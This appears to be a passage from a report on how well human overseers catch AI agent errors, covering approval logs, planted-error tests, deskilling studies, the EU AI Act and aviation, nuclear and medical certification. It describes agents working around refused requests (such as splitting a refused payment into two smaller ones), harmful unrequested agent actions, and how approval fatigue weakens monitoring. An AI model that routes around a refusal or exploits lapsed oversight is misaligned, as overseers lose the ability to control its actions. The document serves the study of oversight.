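Even with the same people, the same tool and the same definition, the rate depends on which errors occur. Suppose an agent makes only two kinds of mistake, one as easy to catch as the missing refunds (9 of 12) and one as difficult as the merged classes (1 of 12). If nine in ten of its mistakes are the easy kind, people will catch

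0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.083 ≈ 68 per cent

If nine in ten mistakes are the difficult kind, the same clerks will catch 15 per cent of all mistakes. An update that removes most of the agent's easy mistakes could cause this shift. The catch rate would then fall even though the clerks were no worse and the agent was better.

A company that reports a catch rate for each kind of error, as well as the average, can recalculate the average when the mix of errors changes, as long as the clerks and their working conditions stay the same. It cannot do this for a kind of error it has never planted, and a new version of an agent may well introduce one.

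## What can be observed in deployed systems

A catch rate from one job is a poor predictor of the rate in another, so ideally a company would study its own overseers doing their usual work. Researchers have studied overseers at work by interviewing people, analysing logs, planting errors in live work and collecting incident reports. These methods keep the deadlines, habits and distractions that a laboratory removes. But unless testers planted the errors, nobody knows how many there were to find.

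### How developers oversee coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and each lasted about an hour. The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and let them explain what oversight meant to them.

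Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions, although some never changed the default settings. They also drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into pieces they could test separately. A payments clerk could do something similar by forbidding the agent to change bank accounts, or by asking it what it intends to pay before it queues anything. Counting approvals and rejections would not measure any of this work.

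Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely watched the agent while it ran, and most never looked at its reasoning. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The researchers suspect that developers could skip monitoring because they gave the agents small, quick tasks. Still, a company that relies on someone to monitor an agent and pause it should check that this monitoring happens.

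Most of the checking came after the agent had finished. One developer read every line of code that would join a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Whenever an agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again, because it might have changed something else. To save time, they took four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Why it can fail | In the payments office |
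|---|---|---|
| Checking the agent's plan instead of its work | The agent may depart from the plan | The clerk approves "pay the balance due" and never checks the amount |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests may not cover the fault | The totals agree, so the clerk ignores the bank account |
| Skimming the output or a summary | Small faults are easy to miss | The clerk reads only the suppliers' names |
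| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | The person cannot recognise a mistake | The clerk accepts a foreign tax rate without knowing the rules |

One developer delivered a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", and a log would record this as a complete review.

The interviews show which shortcuts people take but not how many errors those shortcuts let through, because nobody checked the developers' work. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 were experienced users. The division into stages also partly reflects the interview questions. People who now give agents tasks lasting hours may behave differently.

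### What approval logs contain

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them. Anthropic accepts that most of the commands are probably safe, but thinks the approval rate suggests many people click without reading.

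The difference between commands and plans may mean that people read plans more carefully. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, without having found a mistake.

Many actions never produce a request for approval, so an approval rate doesn't cover them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behaviour inside OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex. A sizeable minority of users there allowed every command beginning with "python", and such commands can start almost any program.

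People also use automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between a user's messages.

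Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but more interruptions may not mean more oversight. Suppose a new user refuses three bad steps when asked and interrupts once, while an experienced user approves everything automatically and interrupts twice. The experienced user interrupts more but intervenes half as many times in total. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave early.

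Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In Anthropic's data, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of interruptions, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Sometimes they had received enough help to continue alone. Anthropic's own model classified the interruptions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations to check its work.

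*SWE-chat* (2026), a separate analysis of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns. Much more often, after about 46 per cent of prompts, they let the agent finish and then asked for a correction. This rate was about the same when the agent wrote all the code. Code written entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 for code written by people alone. The two kinds of code may have come from different projects, so the comparison does not prove that the agent caused the difference. The results do show that users can correct an agent often and still leave security vulnerabilities in its code.

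Published descriptions of log data can also differ on what was measured. Cursor, which makes a programming tool with built-in agents, published figures on changes that people did not accept by hand. Hyrax (2026) reports that the share of agent-written changes saved without a separate acceptance step rose from 7 per cent on 1 January 2026 to 36.3 per cent on 16 May. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a rise from 10 to about 40 per cent within a month, but as a share of developers, so the two accounts cannot both describe the same measurement. Both report a steep rise, but a change saved without this step may still have been read, for example by a colleague who reviewed it later.

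Cursor's users also divide their attention. Cursor reports that 86.6 per cent of its most engaged users started a conversation with one agent while another was running, compared with 25.2 per cent of users in a middle band. The simulator experiments with meters suggest that dividing their attention could make users worse at noticing failures, but Cursor's figures do not measure whether it does.

### Two ways to approve 95 per cent

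A 95 per cent approval rate can come from a good agent with an attentive overseer or from a poor agent with a careless one. If p is the share of payments that are faulty, then

approval rate = 1 − [p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

The log gives only the left side. The right side has three unknowns, and very different values can produce the same result. Here are two invented offices, each handling 1,000 payments:

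| | Good agent, attentive clerk | Poor agent, careless clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty payments | 10 | 100 |
| Faulty payments rejected | 9 | 14 |
| Correct payments rejected | 41 | 36 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 14% |
| Faulty payments approved | 1 | 86 |

The false-alarm rates are also nearly the same, at about 4 per cent. Planting 20 errors would quickly distinguish the offices, since the first clerk would catch about 18 and the second about three.

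Reading time can also help show whether a clerk is paying attention, because an attentive clerk should slow down for unusual payments. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for review times that don't rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. But a clerk who leaves the screen open while doing something else will still appear thorough.

Later reversals are approved payments that someone has to undo. If half of the approved errors come to light within three months, the second company will reverse about 43 payments and the first at most one. Reversals give only a minimum count of errors, because some suppliers never report an overpayment. Having an independent person recheck a random sample of approved payments is better. In a sample of 100, that person would expect to find about nine errors at the second company and probably none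 at the first.

Refusals also need to be followed up. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, refused several requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach stayed within the limit they had tried to set. In the payments office, the agent might respond to a refused payment of €10,000 by queuing two of €5,000. If both were approved, the log would show one successful refusal and two approvals, and someone would have to connect the three to see that the full €10,000 had been approved.

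The same study warns that repeatedly clicking "allow" doesn't show that a person wants the agent to make that decision alone in future. If the company removed the approval step because the second clerk almost never objected, it would be treating poor oversight as proof that none was needed.

### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic has also planted errors in a test designed to resemble ordinary use. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. The displayed command never ran, so approving the request did no harm.

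Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the request. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Each tester contributed only one result, so the results do not cluster by person and the sampling error is small (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 12 to 16 per cent).

The figure may not hold for real work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so the low rate may partly reflect how little the outcome mattered to them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found a much higher rate in another experiment, where people asked to decide on every action refused about 60 per cent of those that went beyond what the agent should do. But seven of their 18 decisions concerned such actions, while Anthropic's testers met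 one dangerous request among many.

Anthropic used its test to support *auto mode*, in which software decides whether to block each command. The software blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. People refused only six of the commands it missed, so also requiring a person's approval for every command would have raised the total to just under 90 per cent. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the people or the software in this test, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Commenting on these figures, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people stop reading constant requests, but he wants more independent confirmation that auto mode is safe, particularly against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

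Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so the rate for auto mode could be lower just because the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

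### What airport screening does

Airports plant fake threats in screeners' live work through *threat image projection*. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, or shows a stored image of a whole bag containing one. After the screener reports the threat or clears the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial and whether the screener detected it. If a screener reports a threat and no message appears, staff treat the threat as real.

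The system measures how often screeners detect artificial threats, and supervisors can break the results down by type of threat. It provides much less information about false alarms, because when a screener flags a bag that contains no artificial threat, somebody has to search it to learn whether the alarm was justified. The system also does not test what follows detection, such as whether staff search the right compartment. Screeners may recognise images they have seen before, or notice that an object looks pasted in. Some bags are also more cluttered than others, so two equally skilled screeners can get different scores.

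The planted images make threats more common, which should itself raise detection. This is a benefit while a company keeps planting errors, and the catch rate it measures describes how people work under those conditions. That rate becomes misleading if the company later stops planting errors.

A similar scheme for payments would need safeguards that X-ray screening does not. Software can remove a false gun from an X-ray image, but a clerk may telephone a real supplier about a false invoice, and an agent could store the planted account number and use it next month. The testers should use invented suppliers, keep planted data out of the agent's memory, and reveal each test as soon as the clerk acts on it. Clerks who are not told about a test could blame the agent for the planted error and trust it less. Someone must also be able to stop the scheme at once if it interferes with a real fraud investigation.

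Fairness to staff is partly a statistical problem. Suppose a company plants 20 errors a month for each clerk and warns anyone who catches fewer than 14. A clerk who catches 80 per cent of errors on average has about a 9 per cent chance of a warning in any month through bad luck, and about a two in three chance of at least one warning over a year.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that when people miss planted errors, employers give them a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse it to judge performance, and that people may start to focus on their scores. A clerk who fears a bad score might reject anything slightly unusual. The company should therefore tell clerks that the scheme exists, publish how it uses the results, and normally review the whole group's results before those of individuals.

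### What incidents can and cannot show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 (some of them the same reports), the approval request did not explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions.

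Reports like these are a good source of faults to plant, but they don't provide a catch rate, because people mainly write them when something has gone wrong. Collections of successes have the opposite bias. Anthropic describes three harmful actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, including an attempt to publish an internal report on a public website. Software stopped all three, but a list of actions stopped by alert employees would have the same bias. A single success shows only that the catch rate is above zero.

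Combining companies' reports of successes with public complaints about losses does not give a reliable catch rate. Suppose clerks stop 60 of 100 frauds. The company publicises two of these successes, and 20 of the 40 losses become public through complaints. An outsider who counted these 22 cases would estimate a catch rate of 9 per cent instead of the true 60 per cent.

### Endoscopists after AI arrived

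Approval logs and planted errors can show how people perform with an AI system, but not whether using it has changed what they can do alone. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

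Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The difference is 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The dispute is about whether the AI caused the fall in the adenoma detection rate. The two periods involved different patients, who may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Critics also pointed out that the centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The researchers did not compare these centres with any that had not introduced AI. Nobody knows how many adenomas there were to find, so the lower rate could mean that doctors missed more or that fewer patients had any.

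If the AI did cause the fall, it may have changed doctors' habits rather than reduced their skill. After only three months, they may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when it was missing. The old habit might return after a few days of unaided work, whereas lost skill would require retraining. Researchers would have to keep measuring unaided performance after removing the AI to tell which had happened.

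### Do agents wear out their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues (August 2026) draw on such findings to argue more broadly that current agent design erodes the abilities people need for oversight. Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than people can review them. Users must review this output while trying to finish their own work, and they learn to stop reading when requests for approval are frequent. They also lose practice at the task, as Bainbridge warned.

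Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make agents worse. Developers often treat approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more of these summaries, and users will then check even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and have not measured it in a deployed agent.

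Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no new experiment. The evidence that people stop paying attention is stronger than the evidence that they lose skills. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's test fits a loss of attention well, although testers who had received 50 requests may have differed from those who had received few. But the same people might return to 17 per cent after a night's sleep, so the result is not evidence of lost skill. The developers' shortcuts also support the paper's argument, but Passi worked on both papers, and the interviews did not follow anyone over time. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Writing an essay is a different task from overseeing an agent, and reduced connectivity while someone is getting help does not establish a lasting loss.

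Some evidence points against a loss of skill. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones, and the interruption rate in *SWE-chat* was stable over time. Neither result rules out a loss of skill, because a user can interrupt without having caught an error. The airline pilots who kept most of their manual skills despite little practice are a better counterexample, although they had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires.

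Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They agree with the second objection, that better explanations and screens would help, but note that no screen can provide rest breaks or remove a bonus for fast approvals. The third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, which they doubt, partly because different users want conflicting things. This last reply does not settle how much oversight each action needs. If software blocks 89 per cent of dangerous commands and people block 14 per cent, it makes sense to let software check routine commands and save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with this approach,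 since they recommend automated checks for properties that need no judgement.

A company could test the claim about skills by randomly assigning its clerks to two groups. One would work with the agent all year, and the other would match invoices by hand one week in every five. Both would take the same unaided test at the start and the end, after a few days of manual work to restore old habits. If only the first group got worse, the company would have good evidence that using the agent all the time erodes skill and that regular practice prevents it.

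## What laws and existing certification regimes require

No law described here requires the payments company to test its clerk. The EU AI Act's human oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems, and paying suppliers is probably not a high-risk use. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so suppose the company also buys an AI system to rank job applicants and has a recruiter oversee it.

### Article 14, clause by clause

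The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it at work. Article 14 mostly covers what the provider must make possible. The July 2026 amendments did not change its wording, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

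Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it in order to detect and deal with anomalies | How many anomalies the overseer must catch, how quickly, and with how many false alarms |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Whether this awareness has to change what the overseer approves |
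| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | How often, and on how difficult a set of cases |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | How often the overseer must do so when the output is wrong |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | How long this may take, and what counts as safe when a task is half finished |

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The two-person minimum is the only number in Article 14, which does not set how many errors reviewers must catch.

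Clauses (a) to (c) correspond roughly to epistemic access in the account by Sterz and colleagues, and clauses (d) and (e) to causal power. The Article barely addresses the account's other conditions, self-control and fitting intentions. For example, a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly could have every ability the Article lists and still accept whatever ranking the system produces.

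What paragraph 1 requires depends on how courts read "effectively". If they read it strictly, a system that recruiters cannot oversee well in practice breaks the rule, whatever controls it has. If they read it leniently, the provider complies by supplying clear information, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the auditor accepts a justification written afterwards.

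### What the deployer must arrange

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out the deployer's duties under Article 26. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend use if it has reason to think that following those instructions may create a risk as the Act defines it. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

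"Necessary support" could include enough time. A recruiter with 30 seconds per applicant can't read the application, so the company would struggle to argue that it had provided this support. But the Act does not set a minimum time, a maximum workload or a test the recruiter must pass, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to two dates:

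- *2 December 2027* for systems the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and justice among these uses.
- *2 August 2028* for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, where the AI is a safety component or is itself the product and the product needs third-party assessment.

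Aircraft and motor vehicles instead come under their own laws, which must take the AI Act's requirements into account. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model as long as the design is unchanged. The company could therefore buy a recruitment system in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, even if the design stays the same.

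A system that changes often will probably lose this exemption sooner, although it is unclear when a series of small updates adds up to a significant change. Similarly, the Act requires a system that has already passed an assessment to undergo a new one after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

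For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, are involved mainly in biometrics and regulated products. Their certificates last at most four years for the listed uses and five for products. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies these bodies can apply to assess, but it sets no test for the people who oversee agents. A certificate applies to the system, so replacing every trained recruiter with a new one would not by itself require a new assessment.

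### The standards in preparation

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Omnibus gives delays in these standards as one reason for postponing the rules. The Commission had proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates. Article 14 could therefore start to apply before a standard on oversight is ready.

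The relevant draft is prEN 18229-3, on human oversight. The German standards body DIN published it on 7 August 2026 for public comment until 7 October (DIN, 2026). According to the public summary in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. The draft is aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, which suggests that it will be more useful to the provider of the recruitment system than to the recruiter's employer. The summary does not mention a catch rate or any other measure of the overseer's performance.

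Part 1 of the same series covers only logging in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from May. Older documents that refer to Part 1 for human oversight are out of date on this point.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is further along, though ISO's pages list different stages. One lists it as under publication, with up to seven weeks of production left, while the French version of the page still shows the final draft at the approval stage. The standard gives guidance on how people control and monitor AI systems, for organisations of every type and throughout a system's life. Because it is only guidance, following it would not prove that a particular overseer can do the job.

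The European Commission also plans guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, according to its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The draft notes that such guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A regulator that recommends planted errors

The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes further than the Act by recommending a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce wrong outputs on purpose. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer switches it on during testing and training, with realistic cases, to see whether people trust the system too much. The guideline is non-binding and grew out of a national trial with companies.

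In one of the guide's examples, an AI system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values. To pass, the doctor must spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose, so the example tests correction as well as detection.

AESIA wants the mode available only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake. This is sensible for insulin doses, but it means the test can't show how often doctors catch errors on an ordinary ward. The guide also leaves out how many errors to plant, how to count false alarms and what score is good enough.

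AESIA's other recommendations would make later checks easier. The system should record both its proposal and the person's final decision, training should end with an assessment, and, in the insulin example, each new version should get particular attention. For high-risk uses, AESIA generally prefers that a person validate each action, even when there are many, rather than only be able to reverse it afterwards. It does not discuss how approving hundreds of actions affects a person's attention.

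### Meaningful involvement in data-protection law

The data-protection rules in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treat a decision about an individual as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. If such a decision is significant, it requires safeguards, including a way for the person affected to contest the result.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its guidance on AI and data protection that human reviewers must actively weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to disagree. If they routinely agree and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The regulator updated this guidance in 2023 and put it under review after the 2025 Act.

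This pressures the company to collect evidence, which Article 14 does not clearly do. A high rate of agreement is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, so the company could plant some wrong rankings in a trial to test whether the recruiter really assesses them.

### Failure tests for autopilots

Aviation authorities have tested people and automation together for decades. Their tests of flight guidance systems, which include the autopilot, show how an assumption about people can stay in use after the conditions that justified it have changed. Sherry and Bashatah describe the US procedure in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*. The manufacturer identifies failures whose effects a pilot has to evaluate. In the test, one of these failures occurs, and the pilot recognises it, reacts and returns the aircraft to normal flight.

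The guidance sets the recognition time at three seconds in climb, cruise, descent and holding, one second during manoeuvres and on approach, and zero just before landing. Under the general flight test guide, test pilots should likewise wait before responding, to represent the time an ordinary pilot would need. The aircraft passes if the pilot can recover it without exceptional skill, strength or alertness.

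So the test measures whether the aircraft can be recovered after a delay of that length, and assumes that the pilot will notice in time. Sherry and Bashatah trace the three-second assumption to a 1968 advisory document, written when crews constantly watched the autopilot. They argue that crews have since moved from commanding the automation to supervising it, while the certification standards have not kept up. Unlike an airline pilot on a routine flight, a test pilot also knows which failure is coming and what to do about it.

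This criticism applies to the payments office. If the company assumes that a clerk notices a wrong account number within five minutes, and then times how long it takes to stop the payment, it could report a successful test even if most clerks never notice the error.

Sherry and Bashatah distinguish two situations that call for different tests. In one, the automation keeps running and the person has to notice that it is doing something inappropriate. In the other, the automation stops and hands over a situation it cannot handle. Their example of the second is Air France flight 447, where ice disrupted the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew faced a stream of error messages. A payments clerk could face either situation, since the agent may pay a fraudster without flagging a problem, or stop halfway through a disputed invoice and ask the clerk to finish it.

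They propose that manufacturers compare the time available with the time people need, for each hazard and across a range of conditions. A design would pass if people finish too late in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. In the earlier time budget example, the clerk and manager were too late for 14 per cent of the faults the clerk recognised, which is 140 times this limit.

It is hardly possible to show such a low rate by observation. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one response in 1,000 is late, testers would need 2,995 independent trials with no late responses. Sherry and Bashatah instead suggest a computer simulation that assigns a range of times to each step of a procedure, based on how visible its cue is and how often people perform it. They also show how a language model could help turn user manuals into such procedures. A simulation can run thousands of trials, but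 its result is only as accurate as the times that go into it, which should come from people who did not know a failure was coming.

They also analysed crashes involving automated driving features. Of the ten rear-end crashes with usable data, seven left no time for any driver to intervene, because avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than 0.7 g. In the other three, the driver responded but did not brake hard enough. Because the sample includes only crashes, it can't show how often drivers intervene successfully. Testers should still calculate the time budget first, since training would not have helped in the seven cases.

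### Nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a more complete test. Its review guide NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012, calls for an *integrated system validation* before a new control room goes into service. Crews work through realistic events in a full-scale simulator, and evaluators judge the equipment, procedures and people as one system.

The participants have to resemble the people who will run the plant. The guide excludes members of the design team and people who took part in earlier evaluations, and it warns against choosing crews for being unusually good. Testers should include both the normal crew and the smallest crew the plant allows. They first run the whole test with a separate crew to find unclear instructions and faulty measurements.

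The scenarios cover normal operation, equipment failures, failures of the control room's displays, and accidents. NUREG-0711 cautions against filling the test with events that are easy to run, familiar from textbooks or likely to end well. A payments company could make this mistake without noticing, because a duplicate invoice is much easier to plant in a test than a fraud that develops over three weeks.

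Evaluators measure the plant's behavior and the crew's task performance, understanding and workload. Before the test, they decide which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help explain the results. If a crew keeps the reactor within limits but misunderstands why a pump stopped, the design may pass on plant behavior, while evaluators use the misunderstanding to identify a display that needs work. If the design falls short on a measure that determines whether it passes, the designers have to find the cause, fix it and show that the fix works.

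The weakness is the small number of crews. If six crews all handle an event correctly, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that more than about 61 per cent of such crews would. Raising that figure to 95 per cent would take 59 crews, all successful, and plants can't recruit that many. Reviewers therefore look for agreement between different measures and for a comfortable margin, and rely partly on expert judgement. The validation gives good evidence that the design has no glaring problem, but weaker evidence about how often crews will fail.

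Even after a pass, the operator needs a programme for monitoring human performance, so that later changes to the plant, its procedures or its training do not undermine what the validation showed. The AI Act's rule on substantial modification, by contrast, covers only changes to the AI system.

### Medical devices, flight decks and cars

In its 2016 guidance on medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to test *critical tasks*, meaning tasks that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. At least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses or patients, carry out these tasks under realistic simulated conditions. There is no pass mark, but the manufacturer has to investigate every error and close call and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

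A test with fifteen people is enough to find common problems. A mistake that 10 per cent of users make has a 79 per cent chance of appearing at least once, and one that 5 per cent make has a 54 per cent chance. When the manufacturer changes the device, it can focus a new test on the tasks the change affects.

For large aeroplanes in Europe, rule CS-25.1302 requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can use the flight deck's equipment safely for all their tasks. Automation must behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The design must also help crews manage errors they can reasonably be expected to make. Manufacturers can support their case with analysis, simulators and flight tests, and new or complex features get closer scrutiny. The rule sets no numerical pass rate.

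Driving rules require more of the machine. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available, using signs such as eye closure and head movement. After asking the driver to take over, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. Approval tests check how the car behaves, but do not require a sample of ordinary drivers to show that they can take over. For assisted driving, where the driver remains responsible, UN Regulation 171 requires the car to warn a driver who stops paying attention.

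Ten seconds is less than the 15 that drivers may need to regain control, according to the figures cited earlier. The automatic stop protects a driver who has fallen asleep, but not one who grabs the wheel after four seconds without understanding the scene, because the car then treats the handover as complete.

| Regime | People in the test | Scenarios | What counts as a pass | When to test again |
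|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None specified | None specified | The overseer has the five listed abilities | After a substantial modification of the system |
| US flight guidance | Test pilots | Selected failures in each phase of flight | Recovery without exceptional skill, after an assumed delay | After relevant design changes |
| Nuclear control rooms | Representative crews | Normal operation, failures and accidents | Criteria that testers set in advance | After significant changes, with monitoring in between |
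| US medical devices | At least 15 from each user group | Critical tasks | Acceptable remaining risk | After changes that affect critical tasks |
| CS-25.1302 | Trained crews, where the evidence includes trials | All crew tasks, with more scrutiny of new features | The authority accepts the manufacturer's case | After relevant design changes |
| UN Regulation 157 | No sample of ordinary drivers | Takeover requests and unavailable drivers | The car monitors, warns and stops as required | After changes that affect the approval |

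### What the US military recommends

Military testers call the joint design of people's roles, training and equipment *human-systems integration*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has published a framework for testing it in AI-enabled systems. The framework helps testers plan what to measure, but each programme sets its own pass mark.

In 2023 the National Academies also reviewed the testing of AI-enabled systems for the US Air Force. According to *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026), the Academies advised developers to choose their measures while designing the system, to include users' trust and whether that trust is justified, and to keep assessing both after the system enters service. The Academies also called for more attention to *human readiness levels*, a scale of how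 ready a system is for the people who will use it.

Testers would have to compare the clerks' trust with the agent's accuracy separately for each kind of payment, because an average can hide misplaced trust, just as overall accuracy can hide a low catch rate.

### What carries over to AI agents

None of these regimes was designed for an AI agent. Stroeve and colleagues exclude adaptive and generative AI from their own assessment framework, and they note that AI for cockpits and air traffic control is still in research and development. They also argue that an AI component's safety depends on the other systems, the people and the conditions around it. Approval of an AI system for one payments office would therefore be little evidence that it is safe in another office with half the staff.

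The nuclear practices of testing representative people with the real procedures and fixing the criteria in advance would work well for AI oversight. The nuclear approach also assumes how long people take to recognize an error, which is unsuitable here because people overseeing an agent are likely to miss the error.

A manufacturer can list every critical task for an insulin pump, but nobody can write test scenarios for everything an agent could do if it handles many kinds of work. The payments agent, for example, might also answer suppliers' emails, negotiate discounts and book travel. The company can limit the approval to paying invoices and block the agent from other work until it has tested the clerk on that too. This makes the agent less useful, but it makes clear what the test covered.

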